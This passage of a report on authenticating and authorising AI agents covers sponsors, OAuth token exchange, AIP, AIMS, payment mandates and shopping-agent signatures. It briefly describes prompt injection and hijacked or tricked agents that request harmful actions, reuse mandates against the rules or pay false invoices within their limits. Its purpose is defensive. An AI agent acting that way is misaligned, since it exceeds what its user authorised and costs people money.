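Similar thefts have continued. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) describes how, from late October 2025, attackers obtained tokens from the customer management company Gainsight and used them to enter Salesforce accounts. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an attacker used an old credential to break into the market research company Klue, took its customers' OAuth tokens and copied their Salesforce data. At least five of the victims were security companies. A retirement process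 should remove old credentials like Klue's, but Klue's customers could not have removed it themselves and could only have limited what Klue's tokens could do.

### One sponsor for hundreds of agents

Requiring a sponsor puts a name in the directory, but that person may know very little about the agent. This is likely to become more common as companies add agents. Simform, a technology consultancy, notes that an agent built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio gets its maker as sponsor by default. Microsoft documents no setting there that lets a company choose a different default. An employee who builds dozens of experimental agents could therefore become the sponsor of all of them.

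If an employee who sponsors many agents leaves, their manager inherits the agents and may never have heard of most of them. After several departures, one manager could be responsible for hundreds. Naming a group as sponsor avoids relying on one person, but every member gets the sponsor's powers, and each may assume that somebody else is checking the agents.

A manager responsible for 300 agents would need 50 hours to spend ten minutes reviewing each one. The manager will probably approve most renewals without looking, and the records will show that a human approved every one. During an attack, investigators might ask whether one of these agents normally downloads the customer database, and the manager would not know.

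The sponsor's record still has some value in that situation, because somebody clearly has the authority to switch the agent off. Expiry dates also help, because the agent loses access if the manager ignores a renewal request, which is usually safer than letting it keep access indefinitely. But they don't help if the manager approves all 300 requests at once.

The burden also depends on how different the agents are. Three hundred copies of a toner-ordering agent with the same blueprint and permissions may need only one careful review, plus a check for copies that behave unusually. The same number of agents, built by different departments for different jobs, need many more decisions. A limit on the number of agents per sponsor would treat these two cases alike.

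Companies can at least detect the problem. Microsoft designed the sponsor records so that an administrator can look up which agents a person is responsible for. Its published limits cap how many sponsors an agent can have, but not how many agents a person can sponsor. For agents that spend money or read customer records, a company could set its own limit per sponsor and require each agent to have a sponsor who works with it. It could also check how often sponsors refuse renewals and how quickly they approve them, since a manager who approves 300 requests in five minutes has almost certainly not reviewed them.

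## Passing authority from a user to an agent and onward

When an agent asks for a company's customer records, a directory entry can establish which agent it is, but not whether an employee sent it or how much of her access she meant to give it. The quickest way to get the agent working is to give it the employee's token, but this is impersonation, because the records system would treat everything the agent did as her actions.

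*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* explains that impersonation can be limited in scope or time. For example, an agent might hold a token that names only the employee and allows only fifteen minutes of reading. These limits reduce the damage a thief could do with the token, but the agent is still impersonating the employee.

### Trading one token for another

RFC 8693, an IETF standard, lets an agent swap an employee's token for one that names both the employee and the agent. The agent makes the swap through an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens for a company's systems.

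1. The agent sends the server the employee's token and another token that proves its own identity.
2. The server checks both and decides whether this agent may act for this employee. Her token can name the permitted agent in advance, in a field called "may_act".
3. The server issues a new token, with the employee in the "sub" (subject) field and the agent in the "act" (actor) field.
4. The agent presents the new token to the records system, which can apply rules to the pair and log both names.

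If the agent sends only the employee's token, the server can return only an impersonation token. Even if the agent also sends its own token, the server may leave the agent's name out of the token it returns. A company that buys software with token exchange should therefore check what its tokens contain.

### Letting the user sign the grant

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed a fuller arrangement. It extends OpenID Connect, a common login standard, and uses three credentials:

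- a user ID token, which comes from an ordinary login and identifies the employee
- an agent-ID token, which identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits
- a delegation token, which the employee signs, and which contains references to the other two, the agent's permissions and an expiry time.

A service that trusts the login provider can check that the three belong together. With token exchange, the service's only evidence that the employee agreed is a statement from the authorisation server. Her own signature is better evidence in a dispute, as long as her software showed her what she was signing.

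The description of the agent's limits can also prevent mistakes. South and colleagues imagine a text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives the agent a patient's whole file, including a specialist's video assessment, which the agent cannot process. The agent adds a standard note that it did not use all the information, but the doctor overlooks the note. If the portal had received a description of the agent as text-only, it could have prompted a person to review the video.

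### Forty records, then five

Suppose Dana handles complaints for an insurance company and may edit 10,000 customer records. At 10:00 she asks her summary agent to report on 40 of them. Five contain letters in Portuguese, so at 10:04 the summary agent passes those five to a translation agent. With token exchange, the three tokens could look like this:

| | Dana's token | Summary agent's token | Translation agent's token |
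|---|---|---|---|
| User ("sub") | Dana | Dana | Dana |
| Current agent ("act") | None | Summary agent | Translation agent |
| Earlier agent | None | None | Summary agent |
| Permission | Edit | Read | Read |
| Records | 10,000 | 40 | 5 of the 40 |
| Valid | 09:00 to 17:00 | 10:00 to 10:15 | 10:04 to 10:09 |

Written out, with the expiry as a clock time for readability, the translation agent's token contains:

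```
{
  "iss": "insurer-login",
  "aud": "records-service",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "translation-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "summary-agent" }
  },
  "scope": "read",
  "records": [112, 348, 507, 731, 964],
  "exp": "10:09"
}
```

The "iss" field names the issuer and "aud" names the service that should accept the token. The inner "act" field preserves the earlier step. The insurer would have to define its own "records" field, since the standard covers only general permissions such as "read".

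Before issuing this token, the authorisation server can compare it with the summary agent's token to check that the five records are among the 40, that the permission is still only to read, and that the new token expires no later than 10:15. If the summary agent had asked for help at 10:12, the translation agent's token should have lasted three minutes instead of five.

The records service can check the issuer's signature, the expiry time, the current agent and the five record numbers. But the token does not show whether the summary agent ever had access to those records, or whether Dana wanted a translation. Jones and colleagues require services to ignore earlier agents when deciding on access, so the token includes "summary-agent" only for the log. The records service has to rely on the authorisation server to have made the comparison.

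#### If somebody steals the last token

If the delegated token is a bearer token, a thief who steals it can read five records until 10:09. Dana's own token would have let the thief edit 10,000 records until 17:00. Requiring proof of possession would protect either token.

Anyone with a stolen token may be able to trade it for others if the authorisation server doesn't check which program is requesting the exchange. The server should therefore authenticate the translation agent again before it accepts the token for another exchange.

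#### If Dana revokes the middle grant

At 10:06 Dana notices that she chose the wrong complaints and cancels the summary agent's access. The authorisation server can immediately stop issuing tokens to the agent, but the agent's existing token may still work. If the records service checks every token with the server, it will refuse the agent's next request. If it only checks signatures and expiry times, it may accept the token until 10:15.

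The translation agent may also keep reading until 10:09, because token exchange creates a new token without tying it to the old one. A server can track which tokens came from which and cancel them together, but the standard doesn't require this. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that records grants as a graph and can revoke one link. If another employee had separately given the translation agent access to the same letters, VERA would leave that access in place. No system can make the translation agent's operator forget what the agent has already read.

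The records service can distinguish Dana from both agents, but it can find the agents' owners only if the insurer verified those owners at registration. The service and anyone else who can read the token see Dana's name, which may be more than an outside translation company needs to know. A thief can use the token unless it requires proof of possession. The insurer can cut off an agent without locking Dana out, but it also has to cancel the tokens further down the chain.

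### Why authority should only shrink

The server's comparison follows the general rule that an agent may pass on some or all of its authority, but no more. The new grant's permissions must be a subset of the old one's, its spending limit must be no higher, and its expiry time must be no later. Without this rule, the summary agent could get around Dana's decision to allow only reading by asking the translation agent to edit a record.

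The rule limits each grant separately, so it doesn't stop an agent from combining grants, for example by reading complaints with Dana's permission and emailing them to a stranger with somebody else's. Zhou and Zhang describe Bounded Agents, which tracks what an agent has done in a session so it can reject forbidden combinations.

Inside the insurer, one authorisation server can enforce the rule because it issues every token. Suppose the translation agent belongs to an outside company and passes one letter to a medical terminology agent at a third company. Each company has its own authorisation server, and the last server may have no reason to trust the first. The two servers may also describe permissions differently. The insurer's "read" might become "viewer", which at the third company also allows downloads. Until the companies agree on what these words mean, the servers cannot check whether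 authority has shrunk.

Tokens alone don't provide enough evidence of how authority was passed on. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that existing standards don't represent the acting agent consistently across kinds of token. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* adds that the entries for earlier agents aren't individually signed. Unless the system signs each step separately, someone with two genuine tokens might therefore combine their steps into a chain that never happened.

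*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes common rules for extending and checking a chain. Some of its six versions disclose only part of the chain. A translation company might want this to avoid revealing its subcontractors, but a service that cannot see a step has less to check. Otsuka and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that OAuth handled one handover well, but that nobody had deployed a standard for verifying longer chains.

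### The Agent Identity Protocol

In *AIP*, Prakash (March 2026) proposes the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), in which each agent adds a signed block to a token instead of asking a server for a new one, so agents carry the evidence of their authority with them. The protocol is meant to work with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Google's Agent2Agent protocol for communication between agents, and ordinary web requests. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers that found no authentication on any of them.

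In Dana's case, the chain would have three blocks:

1. *Authority.* Dana's system signs a block that lets the summary agent read 40 records until 10:15. It also sets a limit on how many times agents may pass the authority on.
2. *Delegation.* The summary agent signs a block that gives the translation agent five of the records until 10:09. It has to state a purpose, such as "translate Portuguese letters".
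3. *Completion.* The translation agent can add a block with a digital fingerprint of its result and the cost of the work.

The records service checks every signature and evaluates the blocks together, so a later block cannot grant more access than an earlier one. It receives both the list of 40 records and the list of five, so it can compare them itself, whereas under token exchange it had to leave that to the authorisation server. The summary agent doesn't need to contact Dana's server before delegating. AIP's simplest set of rules covers only tools, budgets, the number of handovers and expiry times, so the insurer would need a more expressive set to list individual records.

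Long-lived agents have identifiers linked to a web domain. A temporary agent can use its public key as its identifier, and the delegation chain connects it to whoever signed the first block. This shows control of a domain or a key, but somebody still has to check which company controls it.

#### What the tests measured

Prakash implemented AIP in Python and Rust. Checking a token with one signed grant took 0.049 milliseconds in Rust and 0.189 in Python. Each further delegation added 340 to 380 bytes to the token, and a token with five delegations still took under a millisecond to check. In 100 tool calls over a local connection, AIP added about 0.2 milliseconds to an average call time of 0.3.

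That increase is negligible compared with the time an AI model takes to respond. In ten runs in which one agent delegated to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP accounted for 2.35 of 2,749 milliseconds, or 0.086 per cent.

Prakash also made 600 attack attempts, 100 of each of six kinds, and compared AIP with an ordinary signed token and with no authentication:

| Attack | AIP | Ordinary signed token | No authentication |
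|---|---|---|---|
| Using a tool outside the grant | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Delegating too many times | Blocked | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Reusing an expired token | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Signing with the wrong key | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Delegating without a stated purpose | Blocked | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Altering a token | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeded |

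These results show that the software enforces its own rules. They are weaker evidence that it would resist a determined attacker, because each kind of attack was a simple one repeated 100 times. In the two cases where only AIP succeeded, the attack broke a rule that ordinary signed tokens don't have. An agent could also satisfy the purpose rule by writing a false purpose. All the tests ran on one machine, and Prakash lists a comparison with a working OAuth system as future work.

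#### What AIP leaves unprotected

AIP would not fully protect Dana if somebody stole the last token, because, as Prakash acknowledges, the token alone doesn't prevent a thief from reusing it before it expires. The first version also has no working way to revoke tokens and relies instead on tokens that last less than an hour. If Dana changed her mind at 10:06, she would have to wait for both grants to expire, unless the records service had its own way to block the agents.

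Spending limits have a similar gap. AIP sets a maximum for each token but doesn't add up what agents spend. An agent with a limit of $5 could give ten helpers tokens with $5 limits, and every token would pass because none exceeds the original limit. The helpers could spend $50 in total unless other software kept count.

Prakash's defence against a hijacked domain is also weaker than Prakash suggests. An agent publishes its public key in a document on its owner's domain and signs the document with the matching private key. Prakash argues that a forged document would fail the signature check. But an attacker who controls the domain could publish a new public key and sign the document with the private key that matches it. A service that had never dealt with the agent would have no older key to compare with the new one.

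### AIMS: combining existing standards

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026) describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a model for combining OAuth with workload identity standards such as SPIFFE. It deliberately introduces no new protocol. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, who come from companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, submitted the first version as individuals in March 2026, and the IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted it by September. It is still a draft, and the IETF intends it as guidance.

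Under AIMS, the summary agent would prove its identity with a short-lived credential and obtain an OAuth token after Dana approved the access. The token would name Dana in the "sub" field, as before, but identify the agent in "client_id", the field OAuth uses for the requesting program. Most OAuth services can already read this field, but it can't record a chain of earlier agents.

AIMS also forbids giving credentials to the AI model. The software around the model holds them, so a prompt injection cannot make the model reveal them, but it might still make the model request a harmful action.

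To reach another company's service, the agent exchanges its token for a signed grant and presents the grant to that company's authorisation server, which issues its own token. This works only if that server trusts the one that issued the grant. The draft leaves the format of access policies to each organisation, so "read" and "viewer" can still mean different things.

AIMS handles revocation better than AIP. Services can subscribe to security notices, and a service that learns of a cancelled grant must stop accepting the affected tokens without undue delay. If the records service subscribed, it could stop both agents soon after 10:06, as long as the notice identified both tokens. AIMS also requires logs that record the agent, the user, the resource and the decision.

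Prakash criticised early versions of the draft for leaving security sections unfinished, as did Otsuka and colleagues. The July version completes those sections, but mostly by referring readers to the security advice in the standards it combines.

### Provable Authority: checking again before each payment

In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) focus on what may have changed since the user granted permission. They work for ChainIT, which sells identity and payment software, and describe their own design without reporting tests. The system keeps a permanent record of each grant, but a payment also needs a single-use credential and a check that the grant is still valid.

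In one example, Jane, a finance director, may approve payments of up to $100,000 but needs a second approver above $25,000. She lets a purchasing agent pay approved cloud suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month, but does not let it delegate that authority. When the agent proposes a routine payment of $3,800, the system checks Jane's grant, reserves the money and issues a credential for that exact payment. If anyone changes the amount or the recipient's account, the credential no longer matches the payment.

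Reserving the money closes the gap that AIP leaves. Suppose $5,000 of the month's allowance remains and the agent submits two $4,000 payments at the same moment. Each payment alone is within the limit, but the system reserves money for one and refuses the other.

For low-risk payments, the system can rely on a recent copy of the grant's status instead of checking it live. The copy is fresh enough if:

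current time − time of copy ≤ the smaller of the risk limit and the policy limit

If the risk limit is ten minutes and the company's policy allows five, a six-minute-old copy fails. The company therefore knows the maximum delay between revoking a grant and stopping payments, though only a live check removes the delay entirely.

All this requires every payment to pass through a central system. Banks and card networks don't generally accept ChainIT's credentials, so a company would need an adapter that refuses any payment without one. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still cause unauthorised payments by breaking into ChainIT's infrastructure or deceiving an authorised approver.

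| | AIP | AIMS | Provable Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | A new kind of token | A guide to combining standards | A company's control system for payments |
| Who can narrow a grant | The agent that passes it on | An authorisation server | The person or organisation making the grant |
| How revocation works | Tokens expire, usually within an hour | Services receive notices and must act on them | The system checks the grant's status before payment |
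| Does it track total spending? | No | Left to each organisation | Yes |
| Evidence so far | Prototypes and tests on one machine | Several component standards already in wide use | A design and worked examples |

AIMS looks like the most practical starting point for a company that already uses OAuth. AIP is more useful where several organisations need to inspect the whole delegation chain. Where agents spend money, a reservation system like Provable Authority's would be worth the added complexity. The approaches are partly compatible. A company could use AIMS to authenticate an agent, AIP to record its delegations and a separate ledger to enforce its budget.

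### When people have to approve too much

Dana approved one request for 40 records. If the records service had required separate approval for each record, she would have faced 40 requests, plus five more for the translation agent. Like the manager with 300 agents to renew, she would probably have approved most of them without reading them. South and colleagues call this prompt fatigue, and South discusses it as a particular problem with agents that work quickly.

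AIMS could make the problem worse if a company asks for approval too often. It requires the authorisation server to record the user's decision, so a click in the agent's own window doesn't count as authorisation. The server might send a notification to Dana's phone instead. This prevents a faulty agent from inventing her consent, but Otsuka and colleagues argue that such notifications cannot keep pace with autonomous agents.

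South and colleagues recommend setting fixed rules for routine access and asking the user only about unusual or sensitive requests. A user could ask to give an agent access to a project's folders except the financial ones, and an AI model could translate this into exact permissions for the user to correct before the agent starts. They prefer to limit which files and services an agent can use, because ordinary software can enforce those limits even if somebody tricks the agent. Permission to do a task such as "draft a financial report" is much harder to enforce.

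The user still has to understand the list. Forty record numbers are precise, but Dana would more easily spot a mistake in "complaints about storm damage received in November, 40 records". An approval screen should show the description and the number of records, and the server should enforce the exact list.

Zhou and Zhang survey several other ways to reduce requests. MiniScope chooses permissions that cover a whole plan, and Prudentia helps the agent choose a plan that needs fewer approvals. Janus first applies the user's standing rules, then sends the remaining requests to an assistant that can consult the user. Other systems try to predict what the user would allow. Prediction might work for low-risk choices, but guessing that Dana would share a medical letter is a poor substitute for asking her.

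In Blackburn and colleagues' approach, an agent can act alone within set limits and needs human approval outside them. For example, Jane's agent can pay an established supplier, but it needs approval to pay a new supplier or a sum above its limit. Approving one exception doesn't change the agent's limits for the next payment.

A confused deputy could still waste money within those limits. If a dishonest supplier on the approved list tricked the agent into paying five false invoices of $5,000 each, the agent could use up the month's $25,000 without Jane receiving a request. A lower limit would reduce the possible loss, but Jane would have more requests to review.

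## Signed requests and payment mandates for shopping agents

Dana's insurer could check her agents' tokens because it ran the server that issued them. An online shop hasn't issued tokens to most of the agents that visit it, and may never have dealt with the agent, its provider or the customer. Internet companies and card networks are developing signatures that the shop can still check.

Suppose that on Thursday evening Leila asks Errand, an invented shopping assistant, to buy a four-person tent for no more than $250 from any of three shops by Sunday night. Errand's agent keeps checking the shops until one cuts its price to $229, then places the order while Leila is asleep. A week later she disputes the charge. The company that runs Errand is the provider and Leila is the user. Either could be the owner, depending on who has agreed to answer for the agent's mistakes.

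### Signing the first visit

Web Bot Auth is a method for signing the requests that an agent sends to websites. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe it in a draft for an IETF working group. They work for Cloudflare and Google. When Errand's agent first looks at a tent, the method works like this:

1. *Published key.* Errand publishes a public key in a directory at a standard address on its own website and keeps the matching private key.
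2. *Signature.* The agent requests the tent's page and adds three headers, which are lines of information that accompany a web request. They contain the address of Errand's directory, a list of what the signature covers, and the signature itself.
3. *Check.* The shop, or a company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the key for later visits.
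4. *Result.* The request is verified if everything matches and invalid if something doesn't. If the shop can't reach the directory and has no copy of the key, the request is unverified, and the shop handles it like any other unidentified traffic.

The shop doesn't need to have heard of Errand, but it must check that the key came from the address in the request. Otherwise a dishonest developer could sign with their own key, give Errand's address, and make the shop blame Errand for the visit.

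An attacker might also copy a genuine signed request and send it again, which is called a replay attack. How far the copy is useful depends on what the agent signed:

| Part of the request | Must the agent sign it? | What signing it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's domain | Yes | Reuse at another shop |
| Address of the provider's directory | Yes | Passing the request off as another provider's |
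| Creation and expiry times | Yes | Reuse after the expiry time |
| Type of request | No | Turning a request to view a page into one that submits an order |
| Page | No | Reuse on another page of the same shop |
| Digital fingerprint of the contents | No | Changing the details of an order |
| Nonce (a random value for one use) | No | Reuse before the expiry time, if the shop remembers earlier values |

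If Errand's agent signs only the required parts, the signature is little better than a bearer token, because anyone who copies the agent's headers can use them for any request to that shop until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours, but a few minutes would be enough to load a page or place an order.

The draft has no way to revoke a stolen private key. Errand can remove the matching public key from its directory, but a shop that has kept a copy may accept the thief's signatures until it refreshes that copy. In the draft's sample directory, that could take a day.

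A valid signature shows that somebody with a key published at Errand's address signed the request. It doesn't show who runs Errand, whether the agent is safe, or whether Leila asked for anything. Errand could also abandon its address and start again under a new one. Meunier and Major accept these limits because they designed the method for honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a card on which a provider can describe its agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. The card would help a shop set sensible limits, but the provider writes it, so the shop would still have to decide whether to believe it.

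### What Visa's protocol adds

The shop in Leila's case may want to know whether the agent has come to browse or to pay, and whether it is shopping for an existing customer. Visa and Cloudflare introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to provide this information.

Errand would first have to register with Visa, which keeps a directory of registered agents' public keys. According to Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained*, a guide from a payments company, developers must prove their identity to Visa before joining. Visa's check therefore gives the shop some assurance about the company behind the agent, which proof of control over a web domain does not.

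The agent then signs its requests much as it would under Web Bot Auth, with two additions described in Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce*. Each signature has a tag for either browsing or paying, so the shop could let many agents compare prices but be stricter about orders. Each signature must also include a nonce, and Cloudflare, which can check requests for the shop, rejects any request whose nonce it has recently seen. In the sample request, the signature is valid for an hour, but the nonce should stop anyone from using it twice.

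If Leila consents, the agent can also give the shop information about her. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) lists email addresses, phone numbers, loyalty numbers and a reference to a card the shop already has on file. The shop could put the order in Leila's own account, so returning it would be easier than it was for customers of Perplexity's Buy with Pro.

Visa says that a shop can verify both that an agent is legitimate and that it has the user's permission. The first claim is better supported, because the signature comes from the agent's key. To accept that Leila gave permission, the shop has to trust Errand and Visa's decision to register it. The payment tag does not show that she agreed to spend $229 on this tent.

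The September draft of Web Bot Auth uses a single tag of its own and lets a shop ignore signatures with any other tag, including Visa's. A shop that supports only Web Bot Auth could therefore overlook Visa's signature, but an agent can avoid this by adding a second signature to the same request.

### What Leila signed

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed to record what the user authorised. It uses mandates, which are verifiable credentials that state what an agent may buy and how it may pay. The shop receives a checkout mandate covering the goods, and the companies that handle the payment receive a payment mandate covering the money.

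Each mandate has two stages. An open mandate sets limits before the agent has found anything to buy, and a closed mandate approves one particular order. Under the specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, Leila's purchase would go like this:

1. *Draft.* On Thursday the agent writes two open mandates from its conversation with Leila. One describes the tent and names the three shops. The other allows up to $250 from her card until Sunday night.
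2. *Approval.* A trusted screen, which must run on ordinary software instead of an AI model, shows Leila the limits. She approves them, and the signed mandates include the agent's public key.
3. *Offer.* On Saturday night the agent fills a basket, and the shop sends back a signed description of the order, including the price of $229.
4. *Closed mandates.* The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the shop's signed order.
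5. *Payment check.* Leila's bank compares the payment mandate with her limits and gives the agent a payment credential for this order.
6. *Order check.* The shop confirms that the fingerprint matches its own order and that the order meets the limits in the open checkout mandate, then takes the payment.
7. *Receipts.* The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts.

If someone changed the price or swapped the tent after step 4, the fingerprint would no longer match. The single-use payment credentials that Blackburn and colleagues propose give the same protection.

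The limits also reduce the harm from prompt injection, as a spending limit would have done for the headset in the Comet example. AP2 requires ordinary software to check the limits even when a shop or bank uses an AI model to communicate with the agent.

A hijacked agent might still try to use the same open mandate at two shops, since each order could be under $250. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected. But a hijacked agent could ignore this rule, so the bank should keep its own record of mandates the agent has used.

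If Leila were awake, she could skip the open mandates and approve the finished order herself. AP2 notes that an ordinary online checkout would often work just as well in that case. Mandates are most useful when the agent buys something while the customer is away.

#### When the charge is disputed

A week later Leila opens the parcel, finds a two-person tent and asks her bank to reverse the payment. The bank can start with the order the shop signed. If that order lists a four-person tent, the shop sent the wrong product. The signatures prove what the shop promised, although they can't prove what was in the parcel.

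If the order lists a two-person tent, the next record to check is the open checkout mandate. If the mandate specified a four-person tent, the shop should have rejected the order, because AP2 requires it to check every limit in the mandate. But if the mandate listed only "tent", the order was within the limits Leila approved, even if she had typed "four-person" to the agent. AP2 does not specify how an agent should turn a conversation into a mandate, so the dispute would then be over whether Errand wrote the mandate badly or Leila should have read it more carefully.

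Leila might instead say that she never approved any purchase. The mandate's value as evidence then depends on who signed it. AP2 accepts either the user's own credential or a signature from a provider on a list that the shop and payment companies trust. A signature from a key on Leila's phone would be good evidence, unless someone else had used the phone. If Errand signed for her, the bank would have only Errand's claim that she agreed.

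None of this determines who pays when a purchase is disputed. AP2 leaves others to handle disputes and does not specify how long anyone must keep the mandates or how a bank should obtain the shop's copy. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), shops, banks and card networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, the technical body for card payment standards, is developing a framework that would give them access to this information.

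### Tying an agent to a registered company

Leila is a private customer, but many agents will buy for businesses. When the design firm's agent orders twelve chairs, a web signature may identify only the company that makes its purchasing software. The marketplace also needs to know that the order comes from the design firm.

The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a worldwide system of 20-character codes that identify companies and other organisations. Its public database lists the registered name and address of the organisation behind each code. Because anyone can copy a code, entering one on an order form doesn't prove that the order came from that organisation. GLEIF's verifiable legal entity identifier (vLEI) puts the code in a verifiable credential that the organisation can prove belongs to it.

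The credentials form a chain. GLEIF authorises an issuer, which checks the design firm and its representatives before signing the firm's credential. The firm could then sign a narrower credential for its purchasing agent, perhaps allowing it to order office furniture until the end of the month. The marketplace would check each signature back to GLEIF, whose public key it already trusts. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, September 2026) reports on a GLEIF paper that presents verifiable company identity as an essential part of agent payments.

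The vLEI suits a business marketplace because it can identify the owner directly. If Errand's provider had one, Leila's shop could also use it to connect Errand's web address to a registered company. It would not identify Leila, and it doesn't show that a company is honest or can pay its bills.

### Whom each signature identifies

The word "verified" could describe any of these signatures, but each one identifies a different party:

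| Signature | Whom it identifies | What the shop still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Whoever controls the provider's web address | Who sent the agent and what they authorised |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | A developer registered with Visa | What the user authorised |
| AP2 mandate signed with the user's credential | The user who approved the limits or the order | Whether the mandate matches what the user told the agent |
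| AP2 mandate signed by a listed provider | The provider, which vouches for the user | Whether the user really agreed |
| vLEI credential chain | A registered organisation | Whether the organisation is honest |

A shop that uses these signatures can answer the five questions better than Amazon could with Perplexity's Comet browser. It can tell Errand's agent from Leila as long as the agent signs its requests. An unsigned request could come from a person or from an agent whose provider hasn't adopted the method. The shop can trace a signature to a verified developer or company, but not always to the owner. Every shop the agent visits can see Errand's address, but Leila's contact details go only where she has agreed to send them.

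Theft is also less dangerous, because a thief who copies a signed request can't make new ones without the private key, and a stolen open mandate is useless without the agent's key.

This approach is weak on the fifth question. If Leila's agent misbehaves and the shop blocks Errand's address, Leila can still shop by hand, but the block also stops the agents of every other Errand customer. Errand could give each customer's agent its own key and directory, so that a shop could block just one. But Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person can be used to track that person. Every shop Leila's agent visited would see the same key, so shops could combine their records of its visits.

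SpruceID, which sells digital identity systems to governments, describes the same conflict on a larger scale in *Who Sent This Agent?* It argues that putting the owner's identity in every request would let every service along the way track the owner, but omitting it can leave nobody able to find the person responsible. As a compromise, it suggests that a bank or another regulated organisation could keep a record of who owns the agent and disclose it only under set legal conditions.

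### FIDO's attempt at common standards

Errand would have much more work to do if every card network wanted a different kind of proof. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for passkeys, which replace passwords, is trying to prevent this. FIDO Alliance (2026) announced its work on agents on 28 April and set out three aims:

- users should be able to give an agent instructions that others can verify, without sharing their passwords
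- a service should be able to check that an agent is acting for an authenticated user and within set limits
- agents should be able to make purchases within limits that the user controls.

A new FIDO working group covers how people delegate tasks to agents. Its first chairs came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. FIDO's existing payments group, whose chairs come from Mastercard and Visa, is developing the shopping specifications. It is starting from Mastercard's Verifiable Intent and AP2, which Google has donated.

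Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 defines how companies communicate what a user has authorised, while Verifiable Intent provides evidence of the authorisation that each company can check independently. Verifiable Intent links the user to a cryptographic key, often one protected by the user's device. It can also show different parts of the record to different parties, so Leila's bank might see her spending limit but not which tent she wanted.

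If FIDO succeeds, a mandate from Errand should mean the same thing to every shop and bank that adopts the standard. This would address the problem the insurer faced when another company interpreted its "read" permission as "viewer". Shops and banks would still have to decide which providers' signatures to trust.

### Drafts, pilots and live purchases

By late 2026 agents were making real purchases, but most of the standards behind these signatures were still unfinished.

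| Project | State of the documents | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | IETF working group draft of 1 September 2026 | Live, since the draft makes allowances for sites and agents that still use an older format |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Published specification with sample code | Visa has announced live agent purchases |
| AP2 | Version 0.2, under development at FIDO | Sample purchases, plus a PayPal partnership that Eco describes as live |
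| Verifiable Intent | Under development at FIDO | Mastercard's related Agent Pay service is live |
| EMVCo's framework | Draft open for comment | None yet |
| vLEI for agents | GLEIF paper of September 2026 | Proposal |

Early announcements made adoption sound further along than it was. In October 2025, Cloudflare (2025) announced that Web Bot Auth would let agents shop at "millions of merchants globally". That figure is the number of merchants the companies involved could reach, not the number that had started checking signatures. Visa was more careful, explaining in its launch announcement that the first specifications applied only to its own network.

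Purchases by agents moved beyond pilots in 2026. In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, Birch (2026) notes that Visa announced live transactions in July. He also cites Meta's report that shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent, with an average purchase of more than $200. Andrew Shikiar, FIDO's chief executive, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that Mastercard's Agent Pay already supports travel and retail purchases. But he reports hesitation when the stakes are high.

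These accounts show that people are buying things through agents, but not how many of the purchases included a signed request or a mandate. An agent can make a purchase without either by filling in an ordinary checkout form with a customer's card.

Eco gives the most detailed account of who was using Visa's protocol by April 2026. Payment processors adopted it first, because one installation can serve all the shops that use a processor. Shops that had installed it themselves were mostly large ones with their own engineers. The pattern is plausible, but Eco provides no counts and sells a service it presents as complementary to Visa's.

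The card networks were also working out how to accept each other's agents. In September, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) described an effort to simplify payments for companies that deal with several networks. Until that work is finished, Errand may have to register more than once.

### Who gets onto the list

Visa's documentation, *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, refers to "Visa-approved AI agents". Finextra's *The role of Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol in agentic commerce* calls Visa's registry "the guest list at the door". Critics can argue that a company that keeps such a list becomes a gatekeeper.

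Most shops already try to block unwanted bots. Lohe and Allen describe a planned Cloudflare setting that would let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard past a shop's other bot defences. A busy shop owner might switch it on and keep blocking everything else. An agent's access to the shop would then depend on whether it was registered, without the owner ever considering that agent individually.

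Suppose a student writes an agent that finds cheap furniture for her neighbours. She can publish a key and sign every request correctly, but a shop may still block the agent because she isn't registered with Visa. Visa could take months to review her application, charge a fee she can't afford or prefer developers it already works with. Eco reports that the developers who used the protocol most already had formal agreements with Visa. Visa also has a commercial reason to favour agents that pay by card.

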